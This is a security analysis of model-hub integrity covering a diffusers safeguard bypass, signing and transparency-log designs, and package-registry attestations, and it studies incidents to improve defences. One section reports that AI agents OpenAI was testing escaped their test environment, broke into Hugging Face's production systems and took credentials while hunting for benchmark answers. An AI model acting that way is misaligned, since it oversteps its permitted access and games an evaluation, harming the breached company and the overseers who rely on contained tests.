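Hugging Face's `diffusers` library, which runs models that generate images, has a safeguard meant to stop a model from running its own code without the user's permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that Zafran Security found several ways around it.

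In CVE-2026-45804, the library contacted the hub twice, checking the model's configuration after the first request and loading the model after the second. The requests were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests. If the repository changed between them, the library ran a version it had not checked. Only the first download was at risk, because later loads used files already on the computer. Any one user was unlikely to be affected, but a popular model is downloaded so often that the repository could have changed between the two requests for a few users.

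With a pinned commit, both requests refer to the same revision, because any change to the repository creates a new commit. Pinning would have prevented this attack unless the pinned revision was malicious. It would not have protected users from the other flaws Zafran described, in which the check missed code that was already in the model. Hugging Face fixed all of these flaws in `diffusers` on 1 May 2026 by running the check when the library loads the code.

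A public log would help people find out afterwards whether somebody had exploited the gap. Suppose a publisher's account changed a model for two seconds and then restored it. A log that recorded every revision might contain these invented entries:

| Time | Revision | Hash of the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12:40 | 4be1... | 5c0e... |
| 14:31:07 | b72f... | e94d... |
| 14:31:09 | c30a... | 5c0e... |

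The manifest returns to its earlier hash after two seconds, which is unusual enough to investigate. Git's history could also show the change and its reversal, but the owner could squash those commits, whereas the log entries would remain. Companies could then compare the times in the log with their own download records. An investigator would still need a copy of the middle revision, from a victim's computer or the hub's backups, to see what it did.

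The log would have to record each change as it happened. A log that recorded the state of the main branch only once a minute would probably miss the middle entry. Checking downloads against the log would not have prevented the attack by itself, because both versions were genuine entries. The download tool would also have to look up the commit hash once at the start and use it for every request.

A company that pins a model to a commit hash won't receive corrections until someone updates the hash. If the owner squashes the history, the pinned revision may disappear, and the next download will then fail. That is better than receiving a different model without noticing, but a company that depends on a model should keep its own copy.

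Pinning also gives less protection against an intruder who controls the hub. Git recalculates the hashes when it copies a repository, so it should detect files that don't match the commit. For other downloads, Hugging Face's release notes *hf skills add CLI Command* list `hf cache verify`, which checks the files against their checksums. Those checksums come from Hugging Face, so the check doesn't help against such an intruder.

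### Who would run a public log

Hugging Face does not appear to have announced plans to sign models or run a public log. Its *Changelog* (2026) for late May and June includes trusted publishers and new accounts for companies' automated systems, but no model signing. In July, the security section of its documentation index listed GPG signatures for commits but nothing similar for models. In early December, when Clubic asked Jeff Boudier, the head of product, how the company protects users from malicious files, he talked about malware scanning and safetensors, a format for weights that doesn't let a file run code.

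A new owner may make the decision. NVIDIA's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by early December 2026, and US justice authorities were examining it. Boudier told Clubic that the purchase changes nothing for users.

If the sale goes through, NVIDIA would both own the hub and publish models on it. It already signs the models in its own catalogue, which is useful experience. But if it also ran the log alone, rival chip makers and laboratories would depend on NVIDIA for the record of what happened to their models. Even if NVIDIA did nothing wrong, a rival in a dispute over an altered model would want evidence from somebody other than the hub's owner.

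Outside witnesses could ease that worry by countersigning the log, whoever owned the hub. Hugging Face could also hand the log to an independent body before the sale closes. It has already given the safetensors format to the PyTorch Foundation so that the format's future would not depend on one company.

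## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They entered several internal clusters (groups of servers) and obtained credentials that the company's services use. Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. Nobody has reported that the agents altered a public model.

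OpenAI (2026) called the break-in a "platform-level compromise", meaning it reached the hub's own systems, not just a user's account. Publishers and users needed to know whether the hub's models were still the ones publishers had uploaded, and almost everything they could learn about this came from Hugging Face.

### The dates

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public account of the break-in. The company followed it with a much longer technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

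| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action that investigators recovered, outside Hugging Face's systems |
| 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access, and the last recovered action is at 14:14 UTC |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
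| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes the technical report |

Accounts that date the attack from 9 July include two days of activity elsewhere. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected its own wording to say that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents spent about two and a half of those inside its systems. Only the time inside Hugging Face's systems matters for the models.

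Accounts also differ on when OpenAI found out. OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI discovered it only after Hugging Face's announcement. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the connection between the two incidents to 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI found the activity itself, but about a week late.

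### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" and that its container images and published packages were "verified clean". The second claim is stronger because it implies that somebody compared the images and packages with a known good version. The strength of the first depends on where investigators looked for signs of tampering.

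The summary of the July 27 report is firmer. It states that the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets and that the break-in affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages (reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian technology company noze, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describe the checks behind these findings in more detail.

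| What investigators examined | What they found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the agents' actions | About 17,600 actions, from the agents' own logs and Hugging Face's | Any actions they didn't recover, and the encoded material they couldn't read |
| Hugging Face's own source code | The agents had permission to change some of it, but made no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes | Little, if the review covered every repository within reach |
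| Container images and packages | Their hashes matched the expected ones | Where Hugging Face kept the expected hashes |
| An internal database | The agents read it, with no sign of changes or bulk copying | Servers that investigators didn't examine |
| Public models | No effect | How investigators checked the files |

The checks on source code and packages support each other. If nobody tampered with the code or the build instructions, and the finished packages match the hashes from the builds, an intruder has few places left to hide a change. But the match would be weaker evidence if Hugging Face kept the expected hashes on a system the agents could alter.

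The public evidence about models is mostly the record of the agents' actions. The summary describes matching the agents' logs with Hugging Face's platform logs, "in particular" those from its dataset-processing servers and its API (the interface programs use to reach the hub). It doesn't mention logs from the storage that holds the weights. Investigators may well have examined those logs, but readers can't tell. The summary also says Hugging Face deciphered "most" of the agents' encoded commands and data, so some remained unread.

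Hugging Face could have checked the weights by hashing each stored file and comparing the hash with the one in the file's Git pointer. This would take a lot of computing but is feasible. At 1.5 gigabytes per second, roughly the speed that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for very large models, one server would need almost eight days to hash a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and a hundred servers would need under two hours. The comparison would reveal changes to the stored files unless the intruder had also changed the pointer files. Neither noze nor *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions such a comparison.

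Hugging Face's conclusion is still probably right. The agents had a narrow goal, and altering models would not have helped them reach it. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the technical report and noticed that the agents sent every destructive command to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. But this evidence applies only to these agents. A criminal who broke in to plant a backdoor would have had a strong reason to hide the change, so the same kind of log review would be much less reassuring.

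The agents also had more access than "no evidence of tampering" might suggest. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one item that contained 136 keys. It warns against confusing what the agents could change with what they did change.

### What an outsider could check

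Other organisations investigated parts of the incident, but none has published an independent check of the models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on the agents' conduct, which two METR employees and a contractor studied for six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published a technical report in August, mainly about what its models did and how it would secure its research systems. It had asked the security company CrowdStrike to help check its understanding of what the models did, including on Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, but noze listed independent forensic confirmation as still missing after the July 27 report.

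Without access to Hugging Face's servers, an outsider could check a model only against data from somewhere else. Several people might have useful data.

- A publisher who kept the original files can hash them and compare the results with the hashes in the hub's pointer files. This is the best check available, but each publisher can do it only for their own models.
- A company that wrote down a model's commit hash before 11 July can copy the repository with Git again and see whether that revision still matches.
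- Anyone who downloaded a model earlier can compare their copy with the current one. A difference may just be an ordinary update, so they would need to ask the publisher.
- Users of IBM's Granite models or other signed models can check the publisher's signature, provided that they get the expected identity from outside the hub.

These checks show whether the model on the hub is correct today, but not whether it was correct at 3 a.m. on 12 July. An intruder could have replaced the weights for an hour and then restored the originals, and only people who downloaded the model during that hour would have the altered version. They could check their copies with Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command once the hub had removed the intruder and restored its records.

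The audit logs of paying organisations might not help either. Hugging Face describes them as a record of actions by an organisation's members, so they might not include changes an intruder made directly to files in storage.

One outside company recorded a small part of the hub during the break-in. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, describes how a threat-intelligence service automatically examined two public repositories that the agents were using to store files. It catalogued 544 objects, retrieved 510 of them and recorded upload times from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning. Because the service kept its own records, anyone with access to them can check Hugging Face's timeline against them. But they cover less than nine hours and only two of the hub's millions of repositories. A public log would provide hashes and times for every repository, though not the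 files.

### Three designs against an intruder inside the hub

The following analysis assumes a hypothetical intruder who can change any file in the hub's storage and have the hub's signing service sign anything. No report suggests that OpenAI's agents had this much control over models, and Hugging Face had no model-signing service for them to misuse. The assumption is still realistic, because in earlier research the security company Wiz found that it could overwrite every container image in an internal Hugging Face registry that served all of the company's customers.

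Suppose a laboratory publishes a model on 1 June. The intruder gets into the hub on 11 July. At 20:00 on 12 July the intruder replaces the model's weights with a backdoored version, and a hospital downloads the model an hour later. The hub shuts the intruder out on 13 July.

If the hub signs models but keeps no public log, the intruder can have the signing service sign the altered model, and the hospital's check passes. The laboratory gets no notice of the change. It could discover the change by downloading its model and comparing it with the original, but if the intruder restores the original weights at 22:00, any later comparison will show no difference. The remaining evidence would be the hospital's copy and any internal hub logs that the intruder didn't alter.

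The cleanup would also be difficult, because without a log nobody could tell the genuine signatures from the forged ones. The same would be true if NVIDIA's key were stolen. Keeping the key in a hardware device would stop the intruder from copying it and making more signatures after 13 July, but the hub would still have to find the forged ones. Otherwise, it would have to check that every file is correct and then sign millions of models again with a new key.

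Under **hub signing with a witnessed public log**, the hospital's download tool also requires an entry in a public log, and enough independent witnesses must have countersigned the log's checkpoint. If the intruder adds nothing to the log, the altered weights don't match the entry from 1 June and the tool stops. If the intruder adds an entry for the altered model, the hospital's check passes, but the entry is public and permanent. An outside monitoring service can then email the laboratory, and somebody there who knows there was no release on 12 July can raise the alarm that evening. If nobody at the laboratory reads the email, the hospital runs the backdoored model.

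The witnesses would countersign the false entry, since it only adds to the log, but they would be more useful in the cleanup. Suppose the last checkpoint they countersigned before the break-in covered 5,000,000 entries, and the first one afterwards covered 5,030,000. A consistency proof would show that nobody had altered the first 5,000,000, so investigators would need to examine only the other 30,000. The hub could send each publisher the new entries made in its name and ask which ones it recognises.

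That would still be a lot of work. Hugging Face's users created roughly 6,600 repositories a day in 2026, or about 16,500 in two and a half days, not counting updates to existing models. Many publishers would never reply. But the hub could warn users about the unconfirmed entries and leave the rest of its catalogue alone.

**Publisher signing with an outside identity.** In this case the laboratory signed its model in June through its own login service, as IBM does. The intruder can't sign the altered weights with that identity. If the hospital's tool is already set to require the laboratory's identity, the check fails at 21:00 and the hospital never loads the model, even if neither the hub nor the laboratory has noticed the change.

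As with IBM's models, the intruder can still delete the signature and fool a hospital that doesn't know to expect one. The laboratory won't learn of this by watching Sigstore's log, because the intruder never signed anything in the laboratory's name. But the laboratory doesn't need to sign the model again after the break-in, and anyone with the original signature can check their copy without relying on the hub.

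The intruder could also try other attacks. The table assumes that users' tools check by default. Its last column also assumes that they know which identity to expect.

| The intruder's action | Hub signing, no log | Hub signing, witnessed log | Publisher signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an altered copy to one customer | The check passes and probably nobody notices | The customer's tool stops, unless the intruder adds an entry that everyone can see | The customer's check fails |
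| Presents an old, faulty release as the newest | The check passes | The check passes, but monitors can see the switch if the log records which revision is current | The check passes, because the publisher did sign the old release |
| Alters a new model as it arrives, before the hub hashes it | The check passes | The check passes, but the publisher can see that the logged hash is wrong | The check fails if the publisher signed before uploading |
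| Copies the hub's key and uses it after losing access | The forgeries pass until users reject the key | The tool refuses signatures that have no log entry | The hub's key makes no difference |

Hub signing without a log does worst in every row except the one about old releases, where publisher signing does no better. Hub signing still protects against an intruder who reaches only the storage, but the July break-in is a reason not to assume an intruder will get no further.

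A witnessed log complements publisher signatures, partly because it can reveal when someone deletes a signature. If the log's manifests cover every file in the repository, including `model.sig`, deleting that file changes the manifest and adds an entry that the laboratory can see.

### What changed after July

Hugging Face listed its first measures on 16 July. It closed the route the agents had used to enter, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which matters because the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI gave Hugging Face's security team access to its models for defensive work.

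These measures make another break-in less likely or shorter. They don't produce anything that a user can check against a downloaded model.

Hugging Face launched Nightwatch, its paid monitoring service for Enterprise customers, later in the year. In Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*, Hugging Face's Jeff Boudier says it came partly from what the company learned while defending itself in July. Nightwatch sends alerts to the customer's messaging or incident-management software, and Hugging Face then offers a full timeline to help with the investigation. Boudier says the service is limited to paying customers because constant monitoring uses a great deal of AI processing.

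Nightwatch could help a laboratory catch a thief using its upload token, perhaps before many people download the altered model. It is less clear whether Nightwatch would catch an intruder who enters through the hub's own servers, as OpenAI's agents did, because such an intruder doesn't need a customer's account.

In September, NVIDIA announced another response, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which limits the files, networks and credentials an AI agent can use. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* reports an NVIDIA executive's claim that the platform could have prevented the break-in if laboratories had been using it for their tests. However, the platform does not verify model files.

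None of these measures gives the public a way to verify models. As a modest first step, Hugging Face could publish a dated list with the manifest hash of every public model's current revision. At about 200 bytes per entry, a list of 3 million models would take up about 600 megabytes. Publishers could check their own entries, and outsiders could save copies. After another break-in, they would at least have an earlier record that the intruder couldn't change.

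## PyPI and npm: what signing did for software packages

PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, have tried several forms of signing, and researchers have measured their use. On PyPI, publishers almost completely stopped making signatures themselves, but signing spread quickly once the upload tool did it for them. There is much less evidence that either kind of signature stopped attacks, partly because the standard download tools don't check them.

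### PGP signatures on PyPI

For years, PyPI let publishers upload a PGP signature beside each file, the same kind of signature that Hugging Face accepts for commits. PyPI ended this in May 2023. Stufft (2023), a PyPI administrator, explained the decision in *Removing PGP from PyPI* with an audit of the previous three years. Publishers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures, made with 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public key servers, where users would look for them. Nearly half of the others had expired or had no valid link to an identity. Users could identify the signer from only 36% of the keys, or roughly 385. Those keys had signed at most 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time, because only 0.3% of the files had any signature.

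Use of signatures had also fallen. A participant in the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* recalled finding signatures on 4% of uploads in 2016. Hardly anyone seems to have checked them even then. In *PyPI and GPG Signatures*, Warsaw (2016) quotes Stufft as knowing of only one tool that checked them, a program used by the Linux distribution Debian. Stufft added that when a check failed, it was not unusual for Debian's packagers to turn off checking for that project or simply accept the new key.

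PyPI still accepts uploads that include a PGP signature but silently ignores the signature. Some people who repackage Python software for Linux objected in the forum thread. One argued that PGP was the only well-supported way to check who had published a package. That was a fair complaint in 2023, since PyPI's replacement for PGP signatures arrived 18 months later.

### Attestations that come with the upload

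The replacement grew out of trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023 and Hugging Face copied three years later. Publishers no longer had to store an upload token, which gave them a practical reason to use it. By November 2024, more than 19,000 projects had registered a trusted publisher, according to *Attestations* (2024) by the security company Trail of Bits. The company helped PyPI add signing to the same process under a standard named PEP 740. Once a GitHub job has permission to upload, three more steps follow.

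1. The job uses its GitHub identity to get a certificate from Sigstore.
2. It signs a statement that contains the package file's name and hash.
3. PyPI checks that the identity in the certificate matches the project's registered publisher, then publishes the signed statement beside the file.

A file's Sigstore certificate identifies the job that uploaded it to PyPI, in a form that anyone can check. If PyPI had only displayed the job's name, users would have had to trust PyPI that it was correct. GitHub's token contains the same facts as the certificate, but PyPI couldn't publish it as proof because the token is a secret credential.

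PyPI's official upload tool for GitHub has generated attestations by default since 29 October 2024, so about 20,000 packages could produce them without their publishers changing anything. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that npm introduced similar attestations, which npm calls provenance, in 2023.

The table shows what a provenance attestation contains, based on the list in deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. The example is undici, a JavaScript package whose signing identity appears in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of publishing records in five registries. The hashes and the date are invented.

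| Part of the attestation | Example | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the package file | 9c41... | Confirm that the attestation belongs to the downloaded file |
| Repository | `nodejs/undici` | Find the source code |
| Commit | 7d02... | Read the code that the job started from |
| Workflow and branch | `release.yml` on `main` | Read the build instructions |
| Date of the log entry | 3 March 2026 | Compare the release with other events |

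The table doesn't identify anyone who approved the release or describe what the code does. The commit can also be misleading. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found packages whose build job had edited the source and made a new commit before building. Their attestations named the commit that started the job, not the one the package was built from.

### How far signing spread

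PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation. PyPI received more than 3.9 million files that year, so at least 660,000 had one. In the three years before the audit, it received about 50,000 PGP signatures.

Maven Central is a useful comparison because it requires PGP signatures but leaves Sigstore signatures optional. The Maven figures in the table come from Santos-Grueiro, who sampled packages with regular releases.

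| Signature | How publishers come to make it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PGP on PyPI, 2020–2023 | By choice, with their own key | At most 0.3% of files |
| Attestations on PyPI, 2025 | By default, for most who use trusted publishing | 17% of uploads |
| PGP on Maven Central | The registry requires it | 99% of sampled packages |
| Sigstore on Maven Central | By choice | 0.1% of sampled releases |

These figures support the claim that signing spreads when it is automatic or compulsory but stays rare when it is optional. The Maven comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Maven publishers must already sign with PGP and have little reason to add a second signature.

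PyPI's default attestations apply only to publishers who have chosen trusted publishing, which accounted for just over 20% of uploads in 2025. Most of those uploads therefore carried an attestation. A hub that added attestations only to trusted publishing would probably see the same pattern, with high uptake among companies that automate their releases and almost none among people who upload from a laptop.

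Counting packages instead of uploads gives a much lower figure. In May 2026, Solarin and colleagues found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in four registries, depending on the registry, had an attestation on their latest release. The registries contain many packages that nobody updates any more, and a new default doesn't affect those. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of regularly updated npm packages, 51.4% of the popular ones had provenance, compared with 25.9% of those chosen at random.

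A model hub would have the same backlog of old repositories. It holds the files, so it could sign them, but the signatures would let users detect only changes made after signing.

### Who checks the attestations

PyPI checks each attestation when it arrives. At the launch in November 2024, pip, Python's standard download tool, did not check them again on the user's computer, and PEP 740 doesn't define how a download tool should do so. Trail of Bits called the lack of a check on the user's side unacceptable as a final state, because people still rely on PyPI to serve attestations honestly. Trail of Bits was working on a way to add checks to pip through plugins.

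By autumn 2026 there was still no clear sign of a default check in pip. Users must run, configure or switch on the checking tools that Santos-Grueiro discusses. npm has a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, which users must run after installing packages. Go's download tool, by contrast, checks new modules by default.

### Four malicious releases of Ultralytics

Ultralytics is a Python library for running image-recognition models. In December 2024, five weeks after PyPI's default changed, an attacker released four malicious versions of it by two routes.

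The attacker first got malicious code into the project's build process on GitHub. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), version 8.3.41 appeared on 4 December at 20:51 UTC and stayed up for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 followed the next day and was up for an hour. The project's usual publishing job released both versions, so both had valid attestations.

On 7 December, the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI with an old upload token, probably left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. These versions had no attestations.

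PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how investigators used the presence or absence of attestations to work out how the malicious versions were published. The attestations and Sigstore's log showed that the early versions had come through the GitHub job and not from a stolen token. The malicious code was therefore either in the source repository or added during the build, and investigators later traced it to stored files that the build reused. The later versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which suggested that they were published with a stolen token.

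This probably saved the project a lot of time, because the two routes need different repairs. Repairing the build process, for example, did not stop the token from working.

Users, rather than the attestations, first revealed the attack, according to Gooding (2024) in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*. One noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported that the package was using all of a computer's processing power. If pip had required an attestation from the project's usual job, it would have refused the two later versions but still installed the two earlier ones.

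In response, PyPI proposed looking for tokens that a project no longer uses while it keeps releasing through a trusted publisher. Such a token is probably a leftover that the project can revoke. Publishers on Hugging Face can have leftover tokens too.

### Worms with valid provenance

A series of worms, programs that spread on their own, began hitting npm in September 2025. When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for upload tokens and uses them to publish infected versions of that person's packages. *TanStack and the provenance gap* dates the first worm, Shai-Hulud, to 15 September 2025 and a second version of it to November.

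The early worms relied on stolen tokens, which trusted publishing is meant to replace. In 2026, attackers also began publishing through the trusted jobs.

TanStack, a group of widely used JavaScript libraries, released its packages only through trusted publishing. On 11 May 2026, attackers ran their own code inside its release job, took the job's identity token and published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages. These carried a worm, which then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used scheme for grading build security, says the attestations on TanStack's malicious packages were indistinguishable from those on genuine ones. They listed the right repository, workflow and branch because the packages had come from there.

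SLSA grades npm's provenance as level 2, which means that a hosted service ran the build and signed the provenance record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing each other or accessing the signing identity. SLSA argues that a level 3 service would have blocked this attack. The project is defending its own scheme, but the argument is sound for TanStack because the attackers needed both to influence another build and to access the signing identity.

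Provenance would not have helped with keyv, a JavaScript library with about 127 million weekly downloads. On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account behind it, added malicious code to the main branch and made an ordinary release. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes the resulting provenance as accurate, since the build job had used exactly the code in the repository. In an early report, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, Muncaster (2026) counted more than 400 infected packages, and SC Media later put the number above 1,280. Requiring a second person to approve each change might have stopped the release, if the attacker could not turn that requirement off from the same account.

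Other cases followed within weeks. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package in late August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another malicious release in September that would have passed `npm audit signatures`.

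These cases are still a small part of the problem. Santos-Grueiro examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, which covered 4,229 malicious versions of established packages. Attackers published 119 of these through a project's own trusted publisher. The number is probably low partly because most of the attacked packages had no trusted publisher to abuse.

Provenance was more useful for investigating after an attack. In TanStack's case, it identified the two job runs that had published the packages, both of which had failed because a test caught a problem. SLSA points out that an alert for any package published by a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes. The information needed for such an alert was available, but nobody had set one up.

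Rebuilding a package from its source is another way to use the record. An independent rebuild of TanStack's packages would have differed from the malicious ones because the harmful code was not in the repository, while a rebuild of keyv would have matched. A mismatch is weak evidence of tampering on npm, since ordinary packages often fail to match too. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt packages automatically and found that only 53% of completed rebuilds matched for npm packages without provenance, compared with 73% for those with it. Much of the mismatch came from build tools that had changed version since the release.

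### npm's tighter publishing rules

npm now lets a package refuse uploads made with a token. Santos-Grueiro tested this kind of rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks on npm and PyPI that used stolen credentials. It would have blocked the 20 releases that attackers published with only a stolen token. It would have blocked none of the other 21, where the attacker had taken over the maintainer's whole account and could upload as the maintainer.

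npm has also added staged publishing, in which a release waits until somebody approves it with a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. This looks like a better answer to the TanStack attack, because code that controls the build job can't approve its own release. It depends on the maintainer noticing that a release is unexpected, and a busy maintainer may approve it out of habit.

Trusted publishing can have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports one that exposed packages with 10 million downloads. A hub that accepts uploads from outside jobs must match each job to the correct repository, because one mistake can expose every project that uses the feature.

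### What happens when a download tool enforces the evidence

pnpm, an alternative to npm's own download tool, has offered an automatic check since November 2025. It ranks a trusted publisher above provenance alone, and provenance above nothing, and it refuses any version with weaker evidence than an earlier version of the same package. The check is off by default, but Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on.

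The check would have stopped 17 of the same 41 malicious releases. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never had any evidence, so the check had nothing to compare them with. The advisories show the same limit on a larger scale: only 289 of 1,654 attacked packages (17.5%) had earlier evidence that pnpm could have compared with the malicious version. That share depends heavily on a few large attacks, and Santos-Grueiro's statistical range for it is 6.5% to 43.9%.

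Even the 17 may be an overestimate, because attackers could have got 15 of them past the check by adding evidence. For 13 of those 15, provenance from any repository would have been enough, since pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not which repository it comes from.

The check also blocks legitimate releases. With it turned on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and 14 of these failures came from one release. In July 2023, a maintainer of semver, a package that compares version numbers, copied a security fix to an older line and published it by hand as version 6.3.1. Newer versions already had provenance but this one did not, so pnpm treats it as a "possible package takeover". Nearly a thousand repositories that use the check have made an exception for that version.

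Checking the signer's identity would close the gap that lets attackers supply their own provenance, but the check has to allow for routine changes in the certificate. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever the identity in the certificate changes. The rule flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases, usually because the certificate includes the Git branch or tag, which often differs between releases. Ignoring the branch and tag cut this to 13.9%. A hub's download tool could remember the repository and workflow file that signed earlier releases and accept any tag.

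Waiting before installing new releases would have done better than any of this. Half of the malicious releases were online for about three hours or less, and a tool that refused everything less than a day old would have avoided 36 of the 41. But waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, and it delays urgent fixes. Attackers can also delay part of an attack. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes a worm that held back its second stage for 48 to 96 hours on most computers, though it began stealing some data at once.

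The usual conclusion, that signing records help investigators more than they prevent attacks unless download tools enforce them, is right but slightly overstates the benefit of enforcement. The Ultralytics records clearly helped investigators. In this sample, a tool that enforced the evidence would have stopped fewer than half of the stolen-credential releases and none of the releases that came through a project's own trusted job. Enforcement should work better as more packages build up a history of evidence, because an attacker with only a stolen token will then stand out more often.

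### How models differ from packages

Malicious packages tend to be discovered quickly because researchers can read their code and victims notice missing money or a slow computer. In 2025, PyPI dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours. A model with a backdoor may behave normally until somebody types the trigger, and researchers can't read its weights like source code. Waiting a day before using a new release would therefore protect model users much less than package users, and knowing who released the model would help them more than waiting.

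Rebuilding a model is rarely an option, since almost nobody can repeat a training run. A package's provenance leads back to source code that someone can compare with the package, but for most models it would lead only to the job that uploaded the finished file.

Worms should spread less easily through models than through npm packages. Installing an npm package can immediately run its code and bring in dozens of other packages, while loading a safetensors weights file runs no code from it. The risk returns when a model repository includes its own code or uses pickle files, especially if the user loads it on a machine that also holds their upload token.

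A rule like pnpm's might cause fewer false alarms on a model hub, because most of the failed installs of popular packages came from fixes to old version lines, and model publishers seldom maintain several lines in one repository. Many models have only one release, though, so a download tool would have no earlier evidence to compare with. It could compare with the publisher's other models instead, which would suit a laboratory that signs everything it releases.

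Signing every upload by default would remove the clue that exposed the stolen token in the Ultralytics case, because a thief's upload would be signed too. The hub can keep that clue by recording in each signed statement whether the uploader logged in with a stored token, through the website or from a registered job. Santos-Grueiro recommends that package registries publish this information, which they already have. A download tool could then warn users when a model that had always been uploaded from a registered job is instead uploaded with a stored token.

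## Impostors, reused names and malicious uploads

An attacker can reach an open hub's users without stealing a token or breaking in, because anybody can create an account and upload a harmful model. Some attackers take over a name that its owner has abandoned or imitate a well-known publisher, and others use no disguise. The attacker owns the account in all of these cases, so a hub that signed every upload would sign the harmful ones too.

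### Names that change hands

Models on Hugging Face have two-part names such as `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, where the first part is the account, and most software uses this name to fetch the model. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, found that when someone deleted an account, anyone else could register its name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's name, and programs that still used that name would receive the replacement.

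A fictional company, DentalAI, illustrates two ways a deleted account can affect programs that use its models. If DentalAI just deletes its account, programs that use its model `toothfAIry` stop working, which at least warns their users. Suppose instead that a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and then deletes DentalAI's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so the programs keep working and their users get no warning. If an attacker later registers `DentalAI` and uploads a model called `toothfAIry`, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

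Saraf and Balassiano looked for abandoned names in several places.

| Where | What they found | Response they report |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service | It offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the names and got their own code running on the machine that served the model | Google now scans every day for models without an owner and blocks them |
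| Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, a similar service | The same test succeeded | None |
| Kaggle | It offered several models with names that others could register | None |
| Open-source projects | Thousands used such names, including some well-known projects | None |

Vertex AI showed a green tick beside these models, which meant only that Google had confirmed they could run there. Saraf and Balassiano also told Hugging Face about the problem and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

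Signatures like those in Kaggle's prototype would not have helped, because the certificates for the original model and the attacker's model would both name the account `DentalAI`. A download tool that compared the signer's name with last year's would accept the new model. A log that recorded only names and hashes would not reveal the switch either, because the attacker's upload would look like the next revision of `toothfAIry`.

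The hub could fix this by giving each account a permanent number, never reusing it and including it in every signature. It could also log changes of ownership. The entries for DentalAI might look like this, with invented dates and numbers:

| Date | Event | Account number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | `DentalAI` moves `toothfAIry` to `Dentalligence` | 1041 to 2207 |
| 10 March | The owner deletes `DentalAI` | 1041 |
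| 2 June | Somebody registers `DentalAI` | 5893 |
| 2 June | `DentalAI` uploads `toothfAIry` | 5893 |

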